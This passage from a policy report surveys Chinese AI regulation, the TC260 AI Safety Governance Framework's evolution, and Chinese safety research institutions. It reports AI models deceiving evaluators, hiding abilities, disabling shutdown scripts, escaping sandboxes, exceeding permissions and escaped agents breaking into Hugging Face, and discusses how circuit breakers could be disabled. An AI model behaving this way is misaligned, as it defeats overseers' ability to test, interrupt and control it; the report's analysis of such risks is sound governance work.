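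The guide's examples rank political harm slightly above leaks of personal data. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the most severe level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the next. These are only examples, so a sufficiently harmful leak might also reach the top level.

The guide classifies a chatbot teaching hacking techniques as a content incident, but it does not mention other dangerous misuse or loss of control. If Lantern got around a shutdown order without leaking data or attacking a network, its company would have trouble classifying the incident. But the company would already have a response team, drills and a way to suspend the service, which would help with any kind of incident.

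### Campaigns and penalties

The CAC enforces its rules partly through campaigns called *Qinglang* ("clear and bright"), in which its offices and online platforms concentrate on a few problems for several months. A campaign that began in late 2024 dealt with recommendation algorithms. It mainly targeted problems other than forbidden speech, including manipulated popularity rankings, feeds that show people more and more of the same thing, unfair treatment of platform workers and different prices for different customers.

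A 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI had two phases. Mondaq describes the first as an attempt to tackle problems at their source. Officials looked for unfiled models and for tutorials and products that helped people break the rules. They also checked how companies managed training data, content and labels. In the second, they targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and networks of fake accounts that used AI.

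Shanghai's results give an idea of the scale. By June 2025, 15 large platforms there, including Xiaohongshu, Bilibili and Pinduoduo, and the city's AI platforms had:

- blocked or removed more than 820,000 pieces of illegal or rule-breaking information
- acted against more than 1,400 accounts
- taken down more than 2,700 AI agents, which on Chinese platforms can be simple customised chatbots

The operation covered unauthorised face and voice cloning as well as unfiled products, so the total can't show how much of the material was political. The total is also a better measure of activity than of success, because a platform that prevents more violations would have less to remove.

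According to Mondaq, published penalties across the country have mostly concerned content management and missing filings or registrations. Individual cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a wider range of faults.

| Type of fault | Case | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Vulgar exchanges with virtual characters in the chat app Zhumengdao, June 2025 | Shanghai's cyberspace office summoned the company |
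| Filing | Unfiled AI products on Shanghai platforms, 2025 | Platforms removed products and advertising |
| Personal information | A Beijing app that secretly recorded which other apps its users installed, reported in January 2026 | Order to correct, warning and fine |
| Deception by a user | AI-generated videos of fake police interviews, publicised in June 2026 | Police penalty |

A summons is a warning rather than a formal penalty, and removing a product from a platform is milder than prosecuting its maker. None of the four cases involved a model that deceived its testers or ignored its operator. This fits the prediction that agencies enforce what they already measure, but the evidence is weak because officials find a vulgar chatbot by using it, while a company could choose not to disclose its model's failures in testing.

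CSET questions how closely companies follow the standards while racing to release new models. It also criticises delays in publishing them. TC260 uploaded the text of the 2025 standard on 30 June, more than two months after its release, though companies still had four months before it took effect.

### What the procedure protects

The rules also protect people with no interest in politics. If Lantern is suitable for minors, parents must be able to limit how long their children use it, and the company can't sell services to children who are too young to buy them. If Lantern isn't suitable for minors, the company has to keep them out. These duties are older than the 2026 measures on AI companions and apply to chatbots in general.

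Under the privacy rules, the company needs people's consent, or another legal basis, to train Lantern on their personal information, and separate consent for sensitive details. Assessors look for violations in random samples of at least 4,000 items of training data. Users can refuse to let the company train on what they type. The setting for this must be easy to find, and TC260 suggests putting it no more than four clicks from the main screen.

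People whose faces or voices appear in fakes can also benefit. Using someone's likeness without permission is one of the 31 risks, and Shanghai's platforms removed tools for cloning faces and voices. Labels help potential fraud victims less, because criminals have a strong incentive to remove them. They are more useful for preventing an honest user's picture from misleading people when others share it.

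### Downloads, internal use and updates

Open weights are harder to control because the filing is for a service, and a downloaded model can run without that service. If the company publishes Lantern's weights, someone abroad can run them without the filter, the monitoring staff or the labels. In the 2025 standard, the Standardization Administration of China tries to regulate models on users' devices by requiring official activation, a local keyword filter and logs that the user can export or the device can upload. Phone makers can meet these requirements. In July and August 2026, the CAC filed seven services that run on phones, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and it filed three more in the next two months. But anyone with a copy of the weights can ignore the requirements, and it is unclear how regulators could enforce them on open models, according to AI Safety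 in China.

The effects of the training, however, remain in the model's weights wherever it is run. Because the test applies to unfiltered answers, companies have to build some of the required behaviour into the model itself. When the China Media Project put its question about Uyghur culture to a DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, an outside provider, it still received the stock political answer. Content control can therefore affect foreign users whom the CAC's monitoring rules don't cover.

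A model used only inside the company needs no filing, because research and internal use are exempt. Lantern's successor could write code and run experiments inside the company for a year before any official saw a test result. If the model tried to get around its restrictions during that time, the self-assessment would come too late to prevent harm, and it would not cover such attempts anyway.

Companies have more discretion over updates. They must repeat the safety assessment after an "important" change to a model, but the standard doesn't define "important". A company might retest Lantern after replacing the whole model but not after teaching it to use new tools, even though the tools could create more danger. The Cyberspace Administration of China recorded a change to only one filing in September and October 2026, when its list had more than 1,100 services. The notice doesn't describe the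 change, and most updates may not require a new entry. But AI companies revise their models so often that one recorded change in two months suggests the public list is a poor guide to which version of a model people are using.

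## How the AI Safety Governance Framework classifies risk, from version 1.0 to 3.0

China's filing procedure does not test whether a chatbot would stop when ordered to. TC260 covers that risk in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which is not legally binding. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, and in the latest it warns about models that deceive the people testing them.

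### Three families of risk

TC260 sorts risks by their source. In version 3.0, TC260 divides them into three families:

- Inherent risks (内生) come from flaws in the technology itself, including models, algorithms, data and computing equipment.
- Application risks (应用) arise when people use AI carelessly, excessively or maliciously.
- Secondary risks (衍生) are AI's effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. They include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

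The official English text uses both "secondary" and "derivative" for the last family.

If a customer service chatbot invents a refund policy, that is an inherent risk. If a fraudster uses it to write phishing emails, that is an application risk. If thousands of call-centre workers lose their jobs because of it, that is a secondary risk.

TC260 then lists technical countermeasures for each family, matching them to groups of risks rather than to each risk. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks and 21 countermeasures, so some risks share a countermeasure and a few have none of their own. Later chapters cover what governments, companies and industry bodies should do, and give safety advice to AI developers and users. In version 2.0, this advice included more than 30 measures, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework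 to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies should check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment.

### Grading by use, intelligence and scale

Since version 2.0, TC260 has also graded risks by what people use the AI system for, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. A higher grade is supposed to bring stronger safeguards.

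A program that corrects spelling in one office would rate low on all three factors, while an agent that manages power stations across a province would rate high. Mixed cases are harder to grade. A laboratory's most capable model, used only by its own engineers, would rate high on intelligence but low on scale, even though a model that can break out of its sandbox can do damage without many users. Sheehan and Singer describe the grading system as high-level and a bit bureaucratic. TC260 expects each industry's regulators to adapt it.

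In version 1.0, TC260 proposed registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, along with systems used in particular industries. Their makers would have to show that they could protect the system at every stage, including design and testing. Such a register could cover a laboratory's model before its launch. The CAC's filing system still depends on whether a public service can sway opinion, so it does not cover a powerful model with no public users.

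### Who wrote each version

The CAC guided all three versions, but different bodies led the drafting. TC260 led the first and collected views from across the AI industry. CNCERT, the computer emergency response centre, brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies for the second version. Sheehan and Singer found that its acknowledgments list Alibaba, Huawei, universities and leading research laboratories.

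TC260 organised the work on version 3.0 itself. The official notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the participating bodies, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, both of which are under the CAC. It does not mention CNCERT, which may be among the unnamed participants. The South Korean news site OhmyNews, in *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, puts the total at 26 organisations.

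The version led by CNCERT, an emergency response centre that usually deals with hacking, made loss of control a governing principle and gave the effects on jobs, energy and education their own family of risks. The drafter's usual work therefore did not determine which risks went into the text. AI researchers also took part, which evidently helped CNCERT cover risks outside its field. Because the text was non-binding, CNCERT did not have to work out how anyone would test for these risks.

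### What entered when

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead drafter | TC260 | CNCERT | TC260, with two named CAC bodies |
| Families of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, secondary | Inherent, application, secondary |
| Grading | A call for tiered management | Three factors, five grades | The same three factors |
| Safety advice arranged by | Type of organisation or user | Stage of the system's life | Stage of the system's life |
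| Loss of control | A future scenario | Also a governing principle | Also a problem in current models |
| Main additions | | Open-weight models, job losses, strain on resources, more on weapons | Agents, robots, deception of testers, sandbox escape, self-improvement |

Version 1.0 has only two of the three families of risk, although Geopolitechs attributes all three to it. It lists risks now classed as secondary, such as upheaval in the social order, under the ethics of AI applications.

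TC260 also warned in version 1.0 that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make or use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In version 2.0, CNCERT and its partners explained that this could happen because models learn basic weapons knowledge from broad training data, and some can search for more with retrieval tools, according to a passage quoted by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

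The framework's treatment of loss of control also expanded between versions 1.0 and 2.0. In version 1.0, TC260 described AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from people. Version 2.0 added that this could follow a sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence. It also introduced a principle that applies to the whole document, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control".

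The risks of open-weight models were a mostly new subject in version 2.0. Version 1.0 had warned only that flaws in a foundation model could pass to other companies' models built on it. Sheehan and Singer regard 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, including the possibility that criminals will train "malicious models". The subject was a notable one for a Chinese agency to raise, because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models and the government has generally supported them. Version 2.0 proposed little beyond having developers strengthen their assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to another.

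In version 3.0, TC260 gave agents and robots their own headings. The section on robots (officially "embodied intelligence") covers faulty perception, physical accidents, close contact with people and failures that spread from one robot to others. For example, a warehouse robot might injure someone because its model wrongly classified the path as clear, or one robot's fault might disable the whole fleet. TC260 also includes emotional manipulation by robots and accidents for which nobody is clearly responsible.

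In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of 自我递归提升 ("recursive self-improvement"), in which AI helps to improve AI and progress speeds up. The committee wants people to watch whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control. This is one of the central worries of alignment researchers, and a content regulator would not need to raise it to do its job.

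The priorities at the front of the document also changed. In 1.0, TC260 promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and people's legitimate rights. In 3.0, it added risks to 人类生存发展 ("human survival and development") and called for research into common rules on catastrophic AI risks. But both versions gave priority to AI innovation.

### Counting the risks

The table below sorts the entries by the four concerns that anquan covers, as a rough measure of TC260's attention. Each lettered entry counts once, under the concern that best fits its title, or its main harm if the title is ambiguous. "Model behaviour" includes ordinary mistakes such as invented facts. Crime, weapons, supply shortages and effects on society go under "other". The comparison between versions uses only the inherent risks, because TC260 rearranged the rest when it created the secondary family.

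| Concern | 1.0, all risks | 1.0, inherent risks | 3.0, inherent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 4 (15%) | 1 (8%) | 1 (6%) |
| Data | 4 (15%) | 3 (23%) | 5 (29%) |
| Networks | 6 (23%) | 4 (31%) | 4 (24%) |
| Model behaviour | 6 (23%) | 4 (31%) | 6 (35%) |
| Other | 6 (23%) | 1 (8%) | 1 (6%) |
| Total | 26 | 13 | 17 |

Content risks make up a small share of even the full list in version 1.0, which is evidence against the idea that TC260 uses "AI safety" mainly as a polite name for censorship. But the number of entries is a poor measure of their importance. A single entry on content in 1.0 covers false information, discrimination, privacy, national security and "ideological security", while TC260's test for chatbots divides much the same subjects into dozens of risks.

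The share for model behaviour rose only slightly, and it depends on debatable classification choices. Moving algorithmic bias to content, the category that covers discrimination in the chatbot test, would reduce the share to 23% in 1.0 and 29% in 3.0. Data gained as many entries as behaviour did. The new data entries include synthetic training data, which can make a model worse if developers use it carelessly, and false statements about real people.

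Most of the "behaviour" entries concern models that make mistakes or are hard to understand. Only one of the 26 risks in 1.0, the future struggle for control, involves AI acting against people's wishes. TC260 listed it as an ethical risk, after social prejudice and changing attitudes to employment and having children. In 3.0, two of the 17 inherent risks concern models that fail to absorb safety rules or that break them to reach a goal. TC260 now treats this kind of misbehaviour as a defect in existing technology, which makes it a more natural subject for a standard.

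### Alignment in the Chinese text

Both entries are in clause 2.1.1, on model safety. Item (b) attributes unreliable safety mechanisms partly to "insufficient safety alignment" (安全对齐不充分) during training, which leaves the model unable to "internalise" (内化) safety rules. A filter can block a bad answer without the model having internalised anything, so TC260 is describing a fault that engineers would have to correct in training.

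The rest of item (b) is more about how companies release their models. TC260 criticises closed models because their makers alone set the safety rules, which outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. It adds that these rules don't account well for the context of a request. With open models, anyone may remove or weaken the safeguards, and the developer can't update every copy.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the complaint about closed models. The Standard reports that after escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse the attack. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful for this defensive work. The criticism is therefore reasonable, but it also suits Chinese companies that compete with closed American models.

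Item (d), 行为偏离预期 ("behaviour departs from expectations"), is the closest to alignment research. It describes the risk that a model will break rules to complete a task, take system permissions without authorisation, 主动欺骗评测人员 ("actively deceive evaluators") and hide its real abilities. It attributes this behaviour to the model's pursuit of its goal, as alignment researchers usually do, and mentions no attacker.

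In a box below the item, TC260 cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts or behaved differently when tested. It also mentions models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. TC260 says this behaviour challenges AI's 可中断性 ("interruptibility") and the validity of safety evaluations. The second problem also affects TC260's own 2025 standard for chatbots, which relies entirely on such evaluations.

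Clause 2.1.3, on data, uses "alignment" differently. In item (a), TC260 warns that false or biased training material affects a model's 价值观对齐 ("value alignment"). This makes the model's decisions and answers less accurate and credible, and may even lead it to 输出违法信息 ("output illegal information"). TC260 does not specify whose values. The word for values, 价值观, is also in the Chinese phrase for "core socialist values", the heading of the first group of risks in the chatbot test. A Chinese company could therefore satisfy this item by removing forbidden text from its training data, without doing the research that item 2.1.1(b) seems to require.

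### Export controls as a safety risk

TC260 also uses anquan for supply disruption, a danger unrelated to how AI works. Clause 2.1.4(c) describes countries using 技术垄断和出口管制 ("technology monopolies and export controls") to block the global supply of chips, software, tools and services. TC260 classes this as an inherent risk of AI, along with hallucinations and deception. Version 1.0 had an almost identical entry.

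Few English speakers would call an export ban an AI safety problem. The classification is less strange in Chinese, since 供应链安全 ("supply chain security") is an ordinary expression and a company cannot run its models without chips. But a US government decision to restrict chip sales isn't a flaw in the technology, so the entry fits badly with TC260's own definition of inherent risk and makes more sense as a political complaint.

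TC260 evidently objects only to other countries' export controls. Among the countermeasures in version 1.0, it told Chinese developers that they should comply with export control requirements when supplying models and algorithms abroad.

According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI in 3.0 includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. The same appendix in 2.0 began with human control over AI. TC260 has thus grouped a principle that most alignment researchers would welcome with others that belong to China's foreign policy.

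### Remedies for models that misbehave

The countermeasures are better evidence of what the agencies know how to do than the risk list is. Some are security measures that limit what a model can access, and others are meant to change the model itself.

| Problem | Version | Remedy | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI seizes control | 1.0 | Emergency controls in key sectors | Operational control |
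| Nobody can explain the model's reasoning | 1.0 | Make models more explainable and predictable | Close to alignment research |
| Terrorists get weapons knowledge from a model | 1.0 and 2.0 | Keep sensitive material out of training data | Data control |
| AI escapes human control | 2.0 | Final decisions by people, circuit breakers, one-click control | Operational control |
| AI lacks trustworthy goals or values | 2.0 | Value alignment as a basic principle | Alignment |
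| Agents exceed their authority | 3.0 | Unique identities, minimum permissions, human approval of risky actions | Cybersecurity |

Version 1.0's remedy for loss of control was particularly weak. TC260 grouped the risk with ethical risks and gave two countermeasures for the group. One was to filter data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which would not stop an AI system from seizing power. The other was emergency control for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other areas where failures could endanger the public. That could help, but only in those sectors and only if the controls still worked.

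The circuit breakers in 2.0 have the same weakness, because a model might disable them. A company could put them where the model can't reach them, which is a cybersecurity remedy, or train the model not to interfere with them, which is an alignment remedy. Doing both would be wise, because the first works only if the company finds every route the model could use to reach them, and the second is hard to verify.

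TC260's approach to agents leans heavily towards security. Its appendix on managing their risks runs to about nine pages, nearly as long as the entire classification of risks. OhmyNews reports that organisations should give every agent its own identity and no more access than it needs, and require human approval for dangerous operations. According to the report, when they retire an agent, they should cancel its credentials and remove any processes still running. The Korean commentary compares this to managing an employee from hiring to departure. China had a standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, before version 3.0 came out.

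These controls suit the risks in TC260's section on agents. Its four entries cover identities and permissions, tools, memory, and reasoning and planning. The reasoning and planning entry includes an agent that misunderstands its user, strays from its plan or has its goal hijacked. As with OpenClaw, permissions would limit the damage but would not help the agent understand its user.

TC260 treats autonomous cyberattacks similarly. Clause 2.2.3(c) describes an agent that has a legitimate task but 自发生成网络攻击意图, or "spontaneously generates an intention to launch a cyberattack". TC260 classifies this under threats to networks, even though the threat comes from a tool that is supposed to be on the defender's side. It warns that such intentions can turn into real operations when sandbox isolation, real-time monitoring and constraints on the model's behaviour are inadequate. Isolation and monitoring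 are standard security measures, but behavioural constraints could mean either alignment or just another filter.

Version 2.0 does propose some technical work on models themselves. Geopolitechs lists explainability and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on hostile inputs to make it resist them. Companies already have commercial reasons to do this work. Neither method would let a developer determine whether a model behaves well only because it has noticed that it is being tested.

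### How officials and scholars read the changes

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, had already described the shift from content to behaviour two weeks before the release of 3.0. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* lists the five challenges Wang named at a press conference on 1 September 2026: inherent technical weaknesses, control of models, threats from agents, misuse and "technological hegemony".

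Illegal and harmful content came under the fourth challenge, along with research ethics and job losses. Wang, a CAC official, said that as AI moves from answering questions to performing tasks, the risk moves from harmful content to autonomous actions, which implies that content control is no longer enough.

But Wang explained the control problem largely in terms of the bureau's usual work. In Wang's view, frontier models are so good at finding software weaknesses that they have overturned the traditional logic of cyber defence. Wang cited models that had bypassed sandboxes and entered outside production systems during safety tests. These are real failures of control, and the kind that a network defender can see most easily. In the Global Times account, Wang did not discuss models that deceive their testers, although TC260 included them in the Framework two weeks later.

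In the fifth challenge, Wang went beyond export controls and accused some countries of publishing misleading test reports to discredit foreign models, and of using their advantage in training data to spread their own values. These accusations could make cooperation on evaluations harder. If a foreign institute found that a Chinese model had escaped its sandbox, Chinese officials would have to decide whether to treat the result as a warning or as an attack on the industry.

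The people who drafted 3.0 sounded even more like security regulators when they explained it to the public. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, China National Radio's website, Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre identified gaps in compliance testing and in coordination where AI overlaps with data security and personal information. Wang wanted regular professional tests to detect contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of guardrails.

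Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies focused on who would do the testing. Companies would assess themselves, outside bodies would verify the results and regulators would recheck some of them, with the tests changing as the technology did. This system could eventually include tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, and outside checks would help if a company wanted to hide a bad result. But the testing gaps Wang Zhiwei named were familiar ones, which supports the prediction that agencies measure what they already know how to measure.

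Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered extreme risks one of the most important additions to version 2.0 of the framework. In his account, its new principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. Sheehan and Singer quote him as writing that the document brought "existential risks" into policy, including weapons of mass destruction and AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

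Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, saw version 2.0 as a "major leap" from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. Jiang reports that Wang Yingchun also contrasted the new secondary risks with familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation". In this reading, the aim was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

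The CAC published Wang Yingchun's commentary on its own website, so it was at least comfortable with this interpretation, though it doesn't necessarily share Wang's priorities. The Shanghai laboratory studies frontier risks and has an interest in persuading officials that they matter. Loss of control was not new in version 2.0, so "leap" may overstate the change in the text. Still, the new principle made it harder for officials to dismiss the subject, previously placed at the end of a list, as science fiction.

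The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, of the China University of Political Science and Law, emphasised version 3.0's move into the physical world in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a television interview republished by a Hangzhou news site. Wen said that the internet had mostly carried real-world activity and information into virtual space. Agents reverse the direction, since what they do online can have physical effects. This is a good explanation for the new headings, and shows how far the subject has moved from the online information services that the CAC first regulated.

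### A domestic plan or a diplomatic one

The Framework is voluntary, so it could be mainly a message to foreign governments, and some evidence supports this. According to Sheehan and Singer, the 2.0 drafters said the first version was meant to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic proposal. TC260 publishes an English translation with each version. Lin (2025) also linked the first version closely to the initiative in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, a report for the state-run Science and Technology Daily.

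On 15 September 2026, the day after version 3.0 was released, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun pointed to the new Framework as part of China's response, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The Framework's discussion of loss of control was useful to Chinese diplomats when Xi Jinping was expected to visit the United States later that month with AI on the agenda.

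Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that 2.0 was aimed mainly at Chinese readers. TC260 released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly. China used the UN meetings to introduce a separate, vaguer initiative on AI cooperation. The same argument applies to 3.0, which TC260 released at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. All three versions came out during Cybersecurity Week, so the approaching summit can't explain 3.0's release date.

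The text can serve both foreign and Chinese readers. The clause on export controls is partly a complaint to foreigners, but Chinese companies also need advice on unreliable chip supplies. The detailed instructions for cancelling an agent's credentials are probably meant for domestic readers.

The Framework is not binding, but Wen called it a 标尺, or measuring rule, that regulators can use to assess companies. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the English version of the interview, Wen added that companies could win users' trust by following the Framework. Geopolitechs thinks the annual updates let the CAC keep its influence over AI without rushing out new binding rules. If so, the Framework is useful to the agency partly because it is easier to change than a law.

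Xi has also used the framework's vocabulary. In July 2026, he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that authorities should pay attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, Reuters reported. These correspond to two of the three families of risk in 2.0. Xi also said that AI should "always remain under human control", and TC260 used nearly the same words in the fifth principle of 3.0. Influence probably runs in both directions, since officials who draft such documents pay close attention to what the party leader says.

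TC260's actions after each release are the best evidence that the Framework has a domestic purpose. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry the Framework out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, but they expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

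The order of events doesn't always support this account. The Standardization Administration approved work on the mandatory agent standard in June 2026, almost three months before TC260 gave agents their own section in version 3.0 of the Framework. Version 3.0 may still influence the final text of the standard.

Version 1.0 provides a fairer test, because two years have passed since its release. In it, TC260 called for standards on visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content, and warned of AI that might escape human control. Detailed labelling requirements took effect less than a year later, in September 2025, but by late 2026 the filing procedure for chatbots still had no test for loss of control. The CAC had a head start on labelling, having made some labels compulsory in 2023, and checking for a label is much easier than checking what a model would do to avoid being switched off.

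## Where alignment and frontier-risk research sits instead

Chinese researchers test whether models deceive people or ignore an order to stop. Most work in state-backed laboratories, universities and institutes outside the CAC and the security ministries. A company can launch a model without consulting any of these research bodies.

| Body | Parent or backing | Power over AI companies | One output |
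|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | None | A risk framework with limits for dangerous models |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Acts as a safety institute for the city of Beijing | None | ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Eight universities, laboratories and think tanks | None | An international meeting on testing, July 2026 |
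| Universities | Mostly state-run | None | Dozens of safety papers a month |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council | Sets ethics rules for research | Ethical norms for AI, 2021 |
| MIIT | State Council | Issues rules and industry standards | A plan for AI safety standards, 2025 |
| CAICT | MIIT | Runs voluntary tests | AI Safety Benchmark |
| AI Industry Alliance | Managed by CAICT | Collects voluntary pledges | Commitments by 17 companies, 2024 |

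### Two laboratories with different jobs

The Shanghai AI Laboratory both builds AI models and studies their dangers. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, Elmgren and Guest (2024) looked for Chinese equivalents of the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs) and considered the laboratory one of the most promising. But they noted that its main aims were to support China's AI industry and achieve technical breakthroughs. Its safety work included SALAD-Bench, a benchmark that covers psychological manipulation and help with weapons as well as toxic text.

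The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who also chairs TC260's AI group, has proposed a "45-degree line" along which capability and safety would rise at the same rate. The host of the podcast Cognitive Revolution spent two weeks talking to people in China in July 2026 and concluded in *Nathan Goes to China* that Chinese AI was visibly below that line and that people in the field did not much dispute it.

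The laboratory and Concordia AI also publish a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. Under the first version, from 2025, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a "red line", the developer should suspend development or deployment. A companion report applied the framework to more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to the notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. TC260's Framework lists many of the same dangers but has no equivalent rule for suspending development or deployment based on a test result.

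Companies don't have to use the laboratory's thresholds, and few seem eager to publish their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Cognitive Revolution reports that the Chinese signatories had not done so by July 2026. Its host's best guess was that Chinese companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to be overstepping. If so, the companies are waiting for a standard the government has not yet written.

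The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance is more specialised. Its director, Zeng Yi, is an AI scientist who has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the institute as functioning like an AISI for the city. The institute's ForesightSafety Bench includes tests on long tasks in simulated operating systems and databases, where some models exceeded their permissions or failed to comply when a person told them to stop. The institute also does ordinary security work, and in early 2026 it released a tool for auditing OpenClaw.

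### Safety research in universities

In the United States, much early alignment research came from small nonprofits with a few wealthy donors. China has no comparable nonprofit sector, according to Cognitive Revolution, so universities do most of the work, though Concordia AI is a partial exception.

Concordia AI counted a couple of frontier safety papers a month from Chinese researchers in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) put the average at nearly 15 a month and identified 11 research groups that had written many of the papers. In July 2026, Tsinghua University's College of AI opened a safety hub, and the hub's speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as models for it.

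Some of this research is close to the central questions of alignment. In a March 2025 paper, researchers from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute ran 12 leading models through 14,400 simulated decisions in situations such as wars and pandemics. Concordia AI reports that many of the models chose catastrophic actions without malicious instructions and then tried to hide them. Models that reasoned better were often more prone to deception. The situations were fictional, so the results can't show how often a model would behave this way in real use.

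University research may suit the state better than independent nonprofits would. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Working at universities also puts safety researchers on ordinary academic career paths, where spending ten years on an unpopular idea may be harder. But professors often advise China's leaders, and few small nonprofits anywhere have that access.

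### A national association without a laboratory

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes (AISIs) in November 2023, several Chinese groups competed to become the national counterpart. Some set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI. The contest ended in February 2025, when eight institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the AI summit in Paris.

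The association's members include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues argue that forming a network meant the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. The association's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, and in mid-2025 it had no formal secretariat. Its leaders say it has government support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible, though the exact relationship is unclear.

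The party's 2024 decision to create an AI safety oversight system led many observers to expect an institute that would test frontier models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published in AI Frontiers, concluded that the association was more a platform for engagement than a system of supervision. The association represents China at meetings with foreign institutes, while its members do the testing.

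Its activities since then fit that description. In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. A year later it held a private discussion of testing and standards with more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Andrew Yao named three main risks there: misuse, loss of control during long tasks and "cognitive erosion". Yao also described new automated testing methods, but these came from a team at Tsinghua.

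### Ethics reviews and industry standards

The Ministry of Science and Technology raised the question of human control three years before TC260 did in the first version of its Framework. In 2021 the ministry's advisory committee on AI governance, chaired by the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times.

In 2023 the ministry and nine other bodies told universities, institutes and companies to set up ethics committees for sensitive research. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, including highly autonomous decision systems used where safety or health is at risk, and algorithms that can mobilise public opinion, which has long concerned the CAC. MIIT led more specific measures on AI ethics reviews in April 2026.

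Ethics reviews cover laboratory research, which the CAC's chatbot rules exempt. But the institution's own committee conducts the first review before the project starts, when it can ask researchers how they will contain a model but can't yet know whether the finished model will try to escape.

MIIT also has its own route to technical standards. In December 2024 it set up an AI standards committee with a working group on safety and governance. A draft plan from March 2025 included standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers), risk classification and agents. The committee expected to finish them within two to three years, so they should appear by early 2028. They will be industry standards, which rank below TC260's national standards. MIIT can work on a subject that TC260 has neglected, but a later national standard would take precedence.

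The AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages, relies on promises. In December 2024, 17 companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei signed its AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to fund safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their work and study frontier risks, especially those of agents and robots. The signatories could meet some of these promises by testing for forbidden content, and the China Media Project expected them to interpret the pledge that way, but that interpretation is harder to apply to research on the risks of agents.

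CAICT then asked the companies for details of their safety teams and test data by March 2025, and cited the risk policies of OpenAI and Anthropic as references, according to Concordia AI. But the companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments, which put less emphasis than the Seoul commitments on defining when a risk is too great. In early February 2026, 13 companies signed another set of commitments, this one on AI agents.

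### CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has tested AI products as an outside evaluator since 2018 and launched its AI Safety Benchmark in 2024. The risks covered by the benchmark have often differed from those covered in its published results.

| Period | Coverage |
|---|---|
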